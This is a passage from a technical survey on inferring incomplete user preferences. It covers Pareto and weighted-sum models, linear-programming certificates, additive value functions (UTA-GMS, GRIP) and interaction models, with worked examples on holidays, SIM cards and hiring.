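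A Pareto model divides some or all of the criteria into groups and adds up the costs within each group. Then a ≥ b if a's total is at most b's in every group, and a > b if it is also lower in at least one. The user can trade criteria off within a group but not between groups.

George and Wilson's example has three holiday packages. Each criterion has three grades, where 0 is the best (near or cheap) and 2 the worst (far or expensive):

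| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the city centre | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Distance to the beach | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hotel cost | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Travel cost | 2 | 1 | 1 |

One user groups the two distances together and the two costs together. Package a then has a distance total of 1 and a cost total of 4, b has 3 and 2, and c has 3 and 1. She prefers c to b, but a is better than both on distance and worse than both on cost, so she does not rank it against either. Another user groups the distance to the beach with the hotel cost, counts travel cost separately and ignores the city centre. This user ranks b and c equally, and both above a.

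Pareto models are therefore not weak orders, since they can leave two alternatives unranked. The inference test used so far, adding the opposite of a query and checking for inconsistency, depends on completeness and can fail for these models. In an example from George and Wilson, three alternatives have costs d = (5, 0, 1), e = (3, 1, 3) and f = (1, 3, 4), and the user states e > f. No Pareto model satisfies both e > f and e ≥ d, so the test would give d > e. But a Pareto model can group criteria 1 and 2 together and keep criterion 3 separate. The total costs are then (5, 1) for d, (4, 3) for e and (4, 4) for f. This model satisfies e > f but leaves d and e unranked, so d > e does not follow. A program thus needs separate methods for checking consistency and for inference.

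Both problems are easy if each group contains only one criterion. A model that satisfies the statements can then include only criteria that oppose none of them, so the program collects these criteria. The statements are consistent exactly when each strict statement has support from at least one collected criterion. If they are consistent, a ≥ b follows exactly when a is at least as good as b on every collected criterion. For a > b, the program must also check that the criteria on which a and b tie are not enough by themselves to satisfy the statements. The whole procedure takes O(|Γ||C|) time.

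For the SIM cards, the price of calls is the only criterion consistent with both Alpha ≥ Beta and Beta > Gamma, because data and texts each conflict with at least one of these statements. The program infers that the user cares only about calls and ranks the providers Alpha, Beta, Gamma, Delta.

### The cost of unknown groups

If groups can contain several criteria, checking consistency is NP-complete and inference is coNP-complete. If a Pareto model satisfies the statements, merging all its groups into one gives another model that satisfies them, because an alternative whose total is no higher in any group also has no higher total overall. Checking consistency therefore only requires finding one set of criteria whose totals agree with every statement, but the number of possible sets doubles with each added criterion.

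George and Wilson prove that this search is NP-complete by translating SAT, the version of 3-SAT in which a condition can involve any number of variables. Each variable again has one criterion for "true", one for "false" and a helper. A strict statement between two alternatives that differ only on the "true" and "false" criteria ensures that the set contains at least one of these criteria. A second statement, that an alternative scoring 1 on each of these criteria is at least as good as one scoring 1 on the helper, prevents the set from containing both. If it contained both, the preferred alternative would have a total of 2 and the other at most 1, which would contradict the statement because lower totals are better.

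Inference is at least as hard as showing that statements contradict one another. We can check for a contradiction by asking whether the statements imply that one alternative is strictly better than another with identical scores. No model satisfies this preference, so it follows only if the statements are inconsistent.

Models with a single group are enough for checking consistency but not for inference. Suppose the holidaymaker states a > b and a ≥ c. Every model with a single group that fits these statements also gives c ≥ b. But she might consider distance to the city centre and distance to the beach separately. Package a is at least as good as both others on each distance, and nearer to the centre, so the statements hold. Package c is nearer to the centre than b but further from the beach, so c ≥ b does not follow.

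### Comparing Pareto and hierarchical inference

George and Wilson prove that every preference that follows under hierarchical models also follows under Pareto models, even though Pareto models leave many pairs unranked. Arranging the groups of any Pareto model that satisfies the statements as levels, in any order, gives a hierarchical model that satisfies the same statements and therefore the inferred preference. The top level of a hierarchical model cannot oppose a preference that the model satisfies, and each group is at the top in some arrangement, so no group opposes the preference. If the preference is strict, at least one group supports it, so the Pareto model satisfies it too. The same argument shows that Pareto models with single-criterion groups allow every inference that lexicographic models with known scores allow.

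Pareto inference is stronger because every part of the model has to agree with everything the user says, which rules out most models and can rule out all of them. Suppose the user states that Alpha > Beta and Gamma > Alpha. If she looks at the price of texts first and the price of data second, she would have both preferences, because Alpha has cheaper texts than Beta, and Gamma matches Alpha on texts but has cheaper data. But no Pareto model fits both statements, however the program groups the three prices.

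## Assuming a weighted sum of known scores

When hierarchical and Pareto models add up scores, every criterion in a group counts equally. A phone bill instead weights each price by how much the customer uses. With the SIM cards of the previous section, someone who uses 10 MB of data, sends four texts and talks for four minutes pays 118 cents with Alpha, 127 with Beta, 129 with Gamma and 126 with Delta. A program that has the prices but not her usage can model her as comparing weighted sums with unknown, non-negative weights.

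In general, each alternative a has known scores a₁, …, aₚ on p criteria, where higher is now better. The user has a weight for each criterion, and her total for a is

> w · a = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₚaₚ

She considers a at least as good as b exactly when w · a ≥ w · b. This is the same as w · (a − b) ≥ 0, so only the *difference vector* a − b matters.

### Searching for weights

Suppose the user states (4, 1, 2) ≥ (1, 3, 3). The difference vector is (3, −2, −1), so her weights satisfy 3w₁ − 2w₂ − w₃ ≥ 0. Each further statement adds a linear inequality of this kind.

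To test whether a preference with difference vector q follows, the program looks for weights that satisfy all these inequalities but make w · q negative. This is a *linear program*, a problem of minimizing a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities:

> Minimize w · q, subject to w · d ≥ 0 for each statement's difference vector d, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

The last condition only stops the solver from making w · q arbitrarily negative by multiplying all the weights by a large number. The preference follows if the minimum is zero or more; otherwise, the weights that achieve the minimum are a counter-model.

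For example, (5, 2, 1) ≥ (2, 3, 2) follows from the user's statement. The difference between these alternatives is (3, −1, −1), which is the stated difference (3, −2, −1) plus (0, 1, 0). Neither the stated difference nor an extra point on the second criterion can lower her total. The strict preference does not follow, because both alternatives score 8 with weights (1, 0, 3).

A query with difference vector (1, −1, 0) tests whether a point on the first criterion is worth at least as much as a point on the second. The user's statement does not imply this, because the weights (2, 3, 0) satisfy the statement (3 × 2 − 2 × 3 = 0) but give the query a negative value (2 − 3 = −1).

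Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so inference is much easier with weighted sums than with shared levels of unknown membership, where it is coNP-complete. On a finite set of alternatives, weighted sums can reproduce any hierarchical model, so they form the larger class and support fewer inferences. The larger class is still easier to search because weights vary continuously, whereas a program that builds levels has to try combinations of criteria.

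### Certificates

When a preference follows, the program can prove it with a short calculation. The *unit vectors* are (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, …, 0) and so on, each standing for one extra point on one criterion. Farkas' lemma, a basic theorem about linear inequalities, then gives this result:

A non-strict preference follows from the stated ones exactly when its difference vector is a sum of non-negative multiples of their difference vectors and the unit vectors.

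One direction is simple. Any weights that fit the statements give each stated difference vector a weighted total of at least zero. They do the same for each unit vector, because no weight is negative. Any sum of non-negative multiples of these vectors therefore also has a weighted total of at least zero.

For the other direction, we use the fact that the set of all such sums is a *convex cone*, meaning that adding two members or multiplying one by a non-negative number gives another member. If q lies outside this cone, some plane through the origin (a hyperplane, when there are more than three criteria) has the cone on one side and q strictly on the other. We use the vector perpendicular to this plane, pointing towards the cone, as the weights. Every stated difference vector and every unit vector then has a weighted total of at least zero, so the weights fit the statements and are non-negative.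 The weighted total of q is negative, so the weights are a counter-model.

The multiples form a *certificate* that anyone can check by arithmetic. The SIM cards show how much further certificates reach than chains do. The user has stated Alpha ≥ Beta and Beta > Gamma and has never mentioned Delta. The program can still infer that she prefers Alpha to Delta. In this table, positive numbers are cents that the first provider saves her per unit:

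| | Data | Texts | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Alpha's savings over Beta | −1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One and a half times Beta's savings over Gamma | −3 | −3 | 4.5 |
| Half a cent off data | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum: Alpha's savings over Delta | −4 | −2 | 5 |

The first two rows cannot cost her money overall, because they are multiples of preferences she stated, and the third row obviously cannot either. The conclusion is strict because the second row comes from a strict statement. In general, a strict preference follows exactly when some certificate for it uses a strict statement. Beta > Delta does not follow, because the customer in the first paragraph of this section fits both statements but pays a cent less with Delta.

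A program could show this table to a user who asks why it put Alpha above Delta. If she disagrees with the conclusion, the table shows her which of her statements to reconsider. These explanations stay fairly short, because a certificate never needs more terms than there are criteria, however many statements the user has made.

The scores can represent categories as well as quantities. Montazery and Wilson (2020), in *Scaling-invariant maximum margin preference learning*, point out that a program can turn a category into several yes-or-no features, scored 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". It can also add the product of two features as a new one, so that, for instance, a pool counts for more in a luxury hotel. If nobody knows in advance whether such a feature is good or bad, its weight can have either sign, and certificates can no longer use its unit vector.

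With this coding, the three hotel statements from the first section imply a preference in 22 of the 66 pairs, compared with 12 if we assume only a ranking and 42 with lexicographic models. One new conclusion is that a hotel in the centre is at least as good as one outside it, all else equal. The user never compared two hotels that differ only in location, but when the program adds the difference vectors of the three statements, quality and pool cancel out and twice the advantage of the centre remains. Wilson writes that Bridge and Ricci built a recommender system that makes such inferences, using a linear-programming solver and unknown weights on yes-or-no features.

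### Trade-offs in optimization

Certificates and linear programs settle one query at a time, but optimization software may have to compare huge numbers of possible solutions, each with scores on several objectives. Without any information about the weights, it can discard a solution only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The solutions that remain form the *Pareto set*, which is often too large for anyone to look through.

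Marinescu, Razak and Wilson (2013), in *Multi-objective Constraint Optimization with Tradeoffs*, let the user shrink the Pareto set by stating a few trade-offs. In their example, a problem with five yes-or-no decisions and two objectives has eight solutions in the Pareto set. The user says she prefers (0, 1) to (1, 0), so a point on the second objective is worth at least as much to her as a point on the first. This trade-off reduces the eight solutions to two.

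We can check this without a solver. The statement requires w₂ ≥ w₁, and any such weights are a combination, with non-negative multiples, of (0, 1) and (1, 1). One solution is therefore at least as good as another for every possible user exactly when its second score and its sum of scores are both at least as high:

| Solution | Second score | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 24) | 24 | 27 |
| (8, 21) | 21 | 29 |
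| (9, 19) | 19 | 28 |
| (10, 16) | 16 | 26 |
| (11, 14) | 14 | 25 |
| (12, 12) | 12 | 24 |
| (13, 8) | 8 | 21 |
| (14, 6) | 6 | 20 |

The solution (8, 21) beats the last six in both columns. It does not beat (3, 24), which has the higher second score.

Marinescu and colleagues use the same idea for any number of objectives. They compute the extreme weight vectors once, store them as the rows of a matrix, and then compare solutions by matrix multiplication. In their tests on random decision problems, this was up to almost ten times as fast as solving a linear program for every comparison. The number of extreme vectors can become very large when there are many objectives and statements, so the matrix works best when there are few objectives or few statements.

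Trade-offs also shorten the search for solutions. The search algorithm makes one decision at a time and keeps an optimistic estimate of the scores it can still reach. It abandons a branch if a solution it has already found is at least as good as the estimate. Suppose the best results in a branch are (21, 3) and (3, 15). Without trade-offs, the lowest scores that match or exceed both are (21, 15). With the trade-off above, (9, 15) is already at least as good as both, since its second score is 15 and its sum is 24. A solution already found is far more likely to match or beat (9, 15), so the algorithm can abandon more branches.

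The test problems included choosing a set of points in a network that touches every link, where each point has scores on up to five objectives. With 160 points and five objectives, running time fell substantially as trade-offs between pairs of objectives were added. Running time also depended on the form of the estimate. When the program summarized each branch by a single vector of the simpler kind, like (21, 15), it took 972 seconds on average. With two such vectors, it took 166 seconds. The tighter kind, like (9, 15), took 629 seconds with one vector and 370 with two, because calculating it requires solving a linear program each time. The trade-offs were random, so the tests don't show how many trade-offs real users can state or how many solutions those would remove.

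### The same conclusions without weights

The user does not need to have weights in mind for these inferences to be valid. Marinescu and colleagues also consider a user whose preferences may be incomplete but meet three conditions:

- **Pareto:** If a scores at least as high as b on every criterion, then a ≥ b.
- **Independence:** If a ≥ b, then a + c ≥ b + c for any vector c.
- **Scale-invariance:** If a ≥ b, then ra ≥ rb for any non-negative number r.

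A finite, consistent set of statements implies exactly the same preferences under these conditions as under weighted sums. For instance, we can derive (5, 2, 1) ≥ (2, 3, 2) from (4, 1, 2) ≥ (1, 3, 3). Independence lets us add (1, 0, −1) to both sides to get (5, 1, 1) ≥ (2, 3, 2). The Pareto condition implies that (5, 2, 1) is at least as good as (5, 1, 1).

A weighted sum assumes independence, so a given difference in scores is worth the same wherever it occurs. For example, moving a hotel from 2 km to 1 km from the station must be worth as much as moving it from 12 km to 11 km. Many travellers would disagree. The next section covers value functions of unknown shape, which allow the two moves to differ in value.

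### Choice under risk

Economists reached a parallel result for lotteries, which assign a probability to each prize. Under expected utility theory, a person ranks lotteries by multiplying each prize's utility by its probability and adding up the results. This is also a weighted sum, where the probabilities are the known scores and the person's utilities are the unknown weights, which can be negative.

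The standard theory, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, assumes that she can compare any two lotteries. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version without this assumption. A single utility function cannot fully describe incomplete preferences, because it ranks every pair. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, therefore use a set of them. Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries that are reflexive and transitive and satisfy two further axioms:

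- **Independence:** Lottery P is at least as good as Q exactly when a mixture of P with a third lottery R is at least as good as the same mixture of Q with R.
- **Continuity:** If a sequence of lotteries P₁, P₂, … approaches P, another sequence Q₁, Q₂, … approaches Q, and each Pₙ is at least as good as Qₙ, then P is at least as good as Q.

For any such preferences, there is a set of utility functions such that P is at least as good as Q exactly when P's expected utility is at least as high as Q's under every function in the set. The theorem requires the prizes to form a compact metric space. Any finite set of prizes meets this requirement, and so does the set of all sums of money from 0 to 100 euros.

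The geometry is the same as before. Independence makes the differences between preferred and less preferred lotteries form a convex cone, continuity means the cone includes its boundary, and each plane that separates the cone from an outside point gives a utility function. Dubra and colleagues show that the set of functions is unique except for changes that don't affect the preferences it represents, such as adding a constant to a function or combining two of them.

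Suppose a traveller would rather have a medium hotel for certain than a coin toss between a luxury and a budget one. By independence, she must also prefer a lottery with a 50% chance of medium and 25% each of luxury and budget to the coin toss, because the difference between these two lotteries is half the difference between the options she compared. Her statement does not imply that she prefers medium to luxury, since it is consistent with utilities of 4 for luxury, 3 for medium and 0 for budget.

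Preference inference starts with a class of models and derives an incomplete relation. The theorem by Dubra and colleagues works in the opposite direction, deriving the models from such a relation. Together, the two directions show that the axioms describe exactly the relations that inference from expected utility can produce.

*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) extends the result to lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, drawn from a set that need not be a compact metric space. It also covers preferences that satisfy independence but are neither transitive nor continuous, though their representation is more complicated.

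Independence is the axiom most open to doubt. In a famous example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer one million for certain to a lottery with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. In both choices, the safer option has an 11-point higher chance of one million, a 10-point lower chance of five million and a 1-point lower chance of nothing, so the difference vector is the same. A program given only the first preference would therefore get the second one wrong.

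### Changing the units

The choice of units for a criterion, such as euros or cents for a price, is often arbitrary, and it does not affect the inferences described so far. Multiplying all the scores on a criterion by 100 and dividing its weight by 100 leaves every total unchanged, so the same preferences follow. Adding a constant to all the scores on a criterion has no effect either, because the constant cancels out of the difference vectors.

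The choice of units can matter once a program draws conclusions that don't hold for all the weights. In *On the Variation of Max Regret with Respect to the Scaling* (2023), Wilson gives an example in which two versions of a product are scored on reputation and on profit per unit in euros, with weights w₁ and w₂. Version A scores (20, 2) and version B scores (44, 1). The user has stated that (20, 2) ≥ (24, 1), so w₂ ≥ 4w₁, but this doesn't determine whether the user prefers A or B.

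A common way to choose between undecided alternatives is to pick the one with the lowest *max regret*. The regret of an alternative under given weights is how far its total falls short of the best total available, and its max regret is the largest regret under any weights that fit the statements. To keep this number finite, programs usually require the weights to add up to 1. The max regret is then 4 for A and 1 for B, so B looks safer. If profit is measured in cents instead, max regret is about 19 for A and 100 for B, so A looks safer.

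The reversal happens because the weights must add up to 1. This requirement restricts only the overall size of the weights that fit the statements, but regret grows with that size, and the size depends on the unit. *Two Families of Scale-Invariant Regret, and their Monotonicity Properties* (Wilson, 2025) removes the problem by dividing regret by a quantity that grows in the same proportion, such as the average regret of all the alternatives under the same weights. Both versions of the product then have a max regret of 2 in either unit, so the choice of currency no longer makes the measure favour one of them.

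### Learning that survives rescaling

Preference learning methods that choose a single set of weights have a similar problem. Montazery and Wilson examine the *maximum-margin* method, which comes from support vector machines, a standard technique for classifying data. It chooses the weights w that satisfy the statements by the widest margin, where the margin is the smallest value of w · d over all the stated difference vectors d, divided by the length of w.

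In their example, weights can have either sign and the stated difference vectors are (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1). The method chooses weights (½, ½), which give the difference (2, −1) a total of ½, so the first alternative in that pair wins. Multiplying all scores on the first feature by 2 and all scores on the second by 3 changes the chosen weights to (2/13, 3/13) and the difference (2, −1) to (4, −3). The total is then −1/13, so the second alternative wins.

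The weights that the method chooses can also depend on the scale of the scores in the user's statements. For example, replacing a preference for a over b with a preference for 2a over 2b can change the weights, even though the two statements are equivalent under a weighted sum.

Montazery and Wilson's remedy is to accept a preference only if the maximum-margin method gives it under every rescaling. They define one relation for rescaling the features, one for rescaling the statements and one for both at once. This table shows which differences count as preferences in the example:

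| Difference | Plain inference | Every feature scale | Every statement scale | Maximum margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| (3, 1) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| (2, −1) | no | no | yes | yes |
| (2, −1.5) | no | no | no | yes |

A linear program is enough to test a preference under every rescaling of the statements. Ignoring overall size, the maximum-margin method produces a given set of weights under some rescaling of the statements exactly when the weights satisfy all the strict statements and are a sum of non-negative multiples of the stated difference vectors. Testing a preference under every rescaling of the features is harder, because the program also has to search through combinations of yes-or-no conditions.

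The authors compared these relations on data from 13 users of a ridesharing service and 10 people in a survey about cars. Each alternative had seven features, and the users had on average 66 and 35 stated preferences. For each user, the program tried to decide 1,000 random pairs:

| Relation | Ridesharing pairs decided | Car pairs decided | Time per ridesharing pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inference | 8% | 12% | 0.02 seconds |
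| Every feature and statement scale | 16% | 22% | 0.05 seconds |
| Every statement scale | 26% | 35% | 0.03 seconds |
| Every feature scale | 59% | 53% | 3.6 seconds |

Many of the maximum-margin method's conclusions therefore depend on the choice of units. Accepting only the conclusions that hold at every feature scale removes that dependence and still decides over half the pairs, several times as many as plain inference. But the additional conclusions are less secure, because for each one, some weights fit everything the user said and give the opposite answer. The experiment counted how many pairs each relation decided but did not check the decisions against the users' own preferences.

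## Assuming an additive value function of unknown shape

Unlike a weighted sum, an *additive value function* can value the move from 2 km to 1 km from the station more than the move from 12 km to 11 km. It gives each distance its own score, does the same for every other attribute or criterion, and adds up the scores:

> U(a) = u₁(a₁) + u₂(a₂) + … + uₙ(aₙ)

Decision analysts call u₁, …, uₙ *marginal value functions*, and the program is given none of them in advance. If a criterion has a known better direction, its function never falls as an alternative improves on that criterion, but it can rise steeply in some places and stay flat in others. A weighted sum is the special case in which every function is a straight line.

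The model still assumes that attributes do not interact, so a pool adds the same amount to a hotel's total wherever the hotel is. No additive value function fits the diner who prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup, because white would have to score both higher and lower than red.

### Additive and lexicographic inference compared

The three hotel attributes have seven values in total, so an additive value function for hotels consists of seven scores, one for each value. This is equivalent to a weighted sum of yes-or-no features whose weights can be positive or negative. The three hotel statements therefore again determine the preferred hotel in only 22 of the 66 pairs, compared with 42 under the lexicographic assumption.

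One of the lost inferences is that (medium, city, no pool) is at least as good as (luxury, not city, pool). The counter-model is the user from the lexicographic section who gives 2 points for luxury, 3 for the centre and 4 for a pool. She gives the first hotel 3 points and the second 6.

The additive class also contains every lexicographic order on a finite set of alternatives. To find the scores, one can start with the least important attribute and work upwards. Suppose the order of importance is Location, Quality, Pool. A pool gets 1 point. Each step in quality must be worth more than a pool, so budget, medium and luxury get 0, 2 and 4. The centre must be worth more than the best quality and a pool together, which come to 5, so it gets 6. The twelve hotels then have the totals 0 to 11, in lexicographic order. The method works for any finite number of attributes and values, as long as each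 step on an attribute exceeds the combined range of the less important ones.

With infinitely many alternatives, suitable scores may not exist. Suppose price and distance can each take any value in an interval, and any difference in price outweighs any difference in distance. The totals for each price must then span a range, so that different distances get different totals, and the ranges for different prices can't overlap. Each range therefore contains a fraction that no other range contains. But there are more prices in an interval than there are fractions, so no scores can represent these preferences.

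### The UTA-GMS method

In 1982 Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos published UTA, a method that fits an additive value function to a user's ranking of a few familiar alternatives. They divided each criterion's scale into equal pieces, assumed that value changes linearly within each piece, and used a linear program to find one function that fit the ranking. The UTA-GMS method of Greco and colleagues keeps all the functions that fit, and requires only that they never decrease.

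A linear program can handle functions of any shape because only a few points on each function matter. If the user has compared four alternatives and the program is testing a preference between two others, at most six scores occur on each criterion. Including the worst and best ends of the scale makes at most eight points. Any non-decreasing list of values at these points extends to a non-decreasing function, and its values between the points don't affect the comparisons. The unknowns are the values of uᵢ at these points, at most 24 numbers for three criteria.

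The constraints are all linear:

- For each stated preference c > d, U(c) ≥ U(d) + ε, where ε is a small positive number. For each stated tie, U(c) = U(d).
- On each criterion, the value at a point is at least the value at the next lower point.
- The worst score on each criterion has the value 0, and the values of the best scores add up to 1.

The last condition only fixes a zero and a unit. Adding a constant to one marginal value function, or multiplying all of them by the same positive number, leaves every comparison unchanged.

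To test a ≥ b, the program solves one of two problems under these constraints:

a ≥ b is necessary exactly when the minimum of U(a) − U(b) is at least 0, and possible exactly when the maximum is at least 0.

The constraints use ε because linear programs cannot handle strict inequalities, but a badly chosen value can distort the answer. With ε = 0.1, a strict ranking of twelve alternatives would need the first and last totals to be at least 1.1 apart. All totals lie between 0 and 1, so the program would reject consistent statements. *Building a Set of Additive Value Functions Representing a Reference Preorder* (Figueira, Greco and Slowinski, 2007) therefore treats ε as another unknown. In the version used in *Preferential reducts and constructs in robust multiple criteria ranking and sorting* (Kadziński, Corrente and colleagues, 2014), the program adds U(b) ≥ U(a) + ε to the constraints and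 maximizes ε. If no solution has a positive ε, there is no counter-model, and a ≥ b is necessary. To test whether a ≥ b is possible, the program adds U(a) ≥ U(b) instead and checks whether ε can be positive.

### Hiring a sales manager

Greco and colleagues illustrate the method with AGRITEC, an invented firm of about 350 people that makes tools for agriculture and wants a new international sales manager. A recruitment agency has scored the candidates from 0 to 100 on three criteria. These are the scores of eight of the fifteen candidates in the paper's table:

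| | Sales management experience | International experience | Human qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferret | 35 | 62 | 25 |
| Frechet | 9 | 62 | 88 |
| Martin | 0 | 24 | 73 |
| Fourny | 25 | 30 | 12 |
| El Mrabat | 18 | 17 | 14 |
| Fleichman | 7 | 55 | 12 |
| Petron | 6 | 15 | 100 |
| Psorgos | 16 | 9 | 0 |

The chief executive, Mr Becault, sat in on four interviews. He finds Ferret and Frechet equally good, Fourny less good than either, and Fleichman less good than Fourny. Later he adds, with less confidence, that Martin belongs between Frechet and Fourny. The number of decided pairs grows slowly:

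| Statements | Pairs decided, out of 105 |
|---|---|
| None | 23 |
| Ferret = Frechet > Fourny > Fleichman | 34 |
| Ferret = Frechet > Martin > Fourny > Fleichman | 38 |

In the first 23 pairs, one candidate scores at least as high as the other on every criterion. The next 11 follow from chains of comparisons. For example, Frechet is at least as good as Martin on all three criteria and Ferret ties with Frechet, so Ferret is at least as good as Martin.

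After the statement about Martin, the program can also infer that Petron is better than Psorgos, even though no chain leads from one to the other. Becault prefers Martin to Fourny although Fourny has more experience of both kinds, so the step from 12 to 73 in human qualities must be worth more than the step from 0 to 25 in sales experience. Petron's advantage over Psorgos in human qualities, from 0 to 100, contains the first step. Petron's only disadvantage, 6 against 16 in sales experience, lies within the second.

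If the value function were a weighted sum, the same five-candidate ranking would determine the order of 102 of the 105 pairs. A weighted sum is linear in each criterion, so the tie between Ferret and Frechet means that 26 points of sales experience are always worth 63 points of human qualities. Martin's place above Fourny then leaves almost no weight for international experience. The weighted sum also puts Varlot first, mainly for a score of 62 in sales experience, but Becault has compared nobody with a score above 35 on that criterion. If the shape of the function is unknown, sales experience above 35 may add nothing, and Varlot could rank below Ferret.

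Greco and colleagues then consider a ranking of six candidates that places El Mrabat level with Fourny. They report that no additive value function fits it, and Becault withdraws El Mrabat. However, given the scores in the paper's table, at least one such function does fit. It gives sales experience 0 points for a score of 0, 1 point for 7 or 9, 11 for 18 or 25, and 21 for 35. It gives human qualities 20 points for a score of 73 or 88 and 0 for 25 or less, and it gives international experience 0 points for any score. Ferret and Frechet then have 21 points each, Martin 20, Fourny and El Mrabat 11 each, and Fleichman 1, as the ranking requires.

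### How the two relations converge

Additive value functions rank alternatives in weak orders, so necessary and possible preference have all the properties described in the first section. Greco and colleagues also prove that possible preference is *negatively transitive*, which means that if a ≥ b and b ≥ c are both impossible, a ≥ c is also impossible. This is because every fitting function then ranks b above a and c above b, so it ranks c above a.

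Before the user has stated any preferences, a ≥ b is necessary only if a scores at least as high as b on every criterion. If a scores lower on even one, a value function that rises only between the two scores on that criterion ranks b higher. The necessary and possible relations converge as the user adds statements. Once she states a strict preference a > b that did not already follow from her earlier statements, a ≥ b is necessary and b ≥ a is no longer possible.

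The process ends when only one value function fits, as Slowinski, Greco and Mousseau note in *Multi-criteria ranking of a finite set of alternatives using ordinal regression*. The necessary relation is then a complete ranking, though it can become complete earlier because many functions may rank the available alternatives the same way. Comparisons usually leave infinitely many functions that fit. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (2026) studies whether indifference questions can determine the functions exactly for two decision makers whose answers are anonymous.

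### Statements about strength of preference

A user may also be able to say that one difference matters more to her than another. Figueira and colleagues extend UTA-GMS to such statements in a method called GRIP, for Generalized Regression with Intensities of Preference. The user can say that she prefers x to y at least as much as she prefers w to z, either overall or on a single criterion. The overall version becomes the constraint

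> U(x) − U(y) ≥ U(w) − U(z)

and the version for criterion i has uᵢ in place of U. Both are linear, so the program can solve the same kind of problem as before.

For example, suppose a traveller would rather pay €110 for a hotel 11 km from the station than €100 for one 12 km away. This doesn't imply that she would pay €10 more to stay 1 km away instead of 2 km, because her value function for distance could be flat between those two points. But if she also says that getting from 2 km to 1 km matters at least as much to her as getting from 12 km to 11 km, then it is also worth the extra €10, so the program infers (1 km, €110) ≥ (2 km, €100).

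GRIP can also infer comparisons of preference strength, which are necessary or possible in the same sense as preferences. If x necessarily beats y by at least as much as w beats z, this remains true if we replace x with something necessarily at least as good.

Older methods also use judgements of strength but require many more of them. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, the user compares every pair of alternatives on every criterion, and also every pair of criteria. For AGRITEC's fifteen candidates, that would take 318 answers. The method then converts words such as "moderate" and "strong" into the numbers 3 and 5, which Figueira and colleagues consider arbitrary. GRIP doesn't need these numbers, and it lets the user give only the statements they are sure of.

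*Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses more detailed input. In the deck-of-cards technique, the user orders the alternatives and puts blank cards between neighbours, with more cards for a larger difference. The unknowns are the nonnegative increments of each marginal value function from one fixed breakpoint to the next. Each alternative's total value is a weighted sum of these increments, so a piecewise linear value function amounts to a weighted sum with one criterion for each piece.

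Using judgements of preference strength requires an additional assumption, because a ranking does not determine how large the differences in value are. If U represents a user's ranking, so does the exponential of U, which makes differences near the top much larger. GRIP assumes that when a user says one difference matters more than another, she is comparing differences in the additive function. If she has some other scale in mind, her statements can rule out the function that correctly describes her choices.

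### Which statements led to a conclusion

With a dozen statements and infinitely many functions, a user will not easily see why the program ranks one alternative above another. Kadziński and colleagues propose showing her a *preferential reduct*, a set of her own statements that implies the conclusion but no longer does if any one is removed. A reduct is less detailed than a certificate, which also lists the multiples, but she can read it without doing arithmetic.

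Their example ranks 24 countries in Asia and Australasia by how democratic they are, using five scores from the Economist Intelligence Unit. The value functions in it are straight lines, but the procedure works for any shape. A decision maker states five preferences:

1. Japan > South Korea
2. Fiji > Thailand
3. Philippines > Mongolia
4. Indonesia > Malaysia
5. Kyrgyzstan > Kazakhstan

The program infers that Papua New Guinea is at least as democratic as Malaysia. To explain this, it removes the statements one at a time, putting a statement back only if the conclusion no longer follows without it. Suppose it starts with statement 2. The conclusion follows from the other four, so statement 2 stays out. The program then finds that it needs statements 1 and 3, can leave out statement 4, and needs statement 5. The explanation is therefore statements 1, 3 and 5.

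The result depends on the order in which the program tries to remove statements. If it starts with statement 1 and goes down the list, only statements 2 and 3 remain. A set from which nothing can be removed is thus not always the smallest possible one, so finding the shortest explanation requires a search. Both explanations include the statement about the Philippines and Mongolia. Without it, the conclusion would not follow from the other four.

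The same method explains positions in the ranking. Without any statements, Kazakhstan could come anywhere from 14th to 23rd. With all five, it comes 16th under every value function that fits them. The explanation for this position consists of statements 2, 3 and 5.

### Interactions

An additive value function cannot represent the preferences of a guest who wants a pool only if the hotel is far from the beach. The most studied model for such cases is the Choquet integral, which gives a weight to every set of criteria, not just to each criterion. If each feature is either present or absent, the value of an alternative is the weight of the set of features it has. For example, a pool and a beach might each have a weight of 0.6, but the two together only 0.7.

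Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions*, use a more general model of this kind. It describes preferences between sets of items, such as combinations of frozen yogurt flavours. A list θ names the items and combinations that have scores of their own, and the value of a set A is the sum of the scores of everything on the list that A contains:

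> f(A) = sum of v(S), for all S in θ that are contained in A

In one example, four flavours score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the combination of the first three flavours scores −10. These five numbers reproduce a ranking of all sixteen possible sets. Scoring every combination of up to three flavours would take fourteen numbers.

For a fixed list, a linear program can test whether a preference follows from the stated ones. But if the list includes every combination, the model can represent any ranking of the sets, so the program can infer only what follows from chaining stated preferences together. A shorter list allows fewer rankings and therefore more inferences. Gilbert and colleagues look for the simplest lists that fit the stated preferences and predict a new preference only if it holds for all of those lists and all the scores that fit them.

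The program makes a prediction only when all the simplest lists agree, because equally simple lists can give opposite answers. Suppose a customer says only that she prefers mango to mint. A list with just mango can explain this by giving mango a positive score, which makes mango and mint together better than nothing. A list with just mint has to give mint a negative score, which makes the two together worse than nothing. The program therefore doesn't predict whether she prefers both to nothing.

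This method, unlike ordinary inference, sometimes withdraws a conclusion when the user adds a statement consistent with the earlier ones. Suppose a customer prefers strawberry to nothing and mint to nothing. The simplest list has one positive score for each, so the program predicts that she prefers the two together to nothing. She then says that she prefers strawberry alone to strawberry with mint. The list must now include a negative score for the combination, and that score could be large enough to make the two together worse than nothing, so the program drops its prediction.

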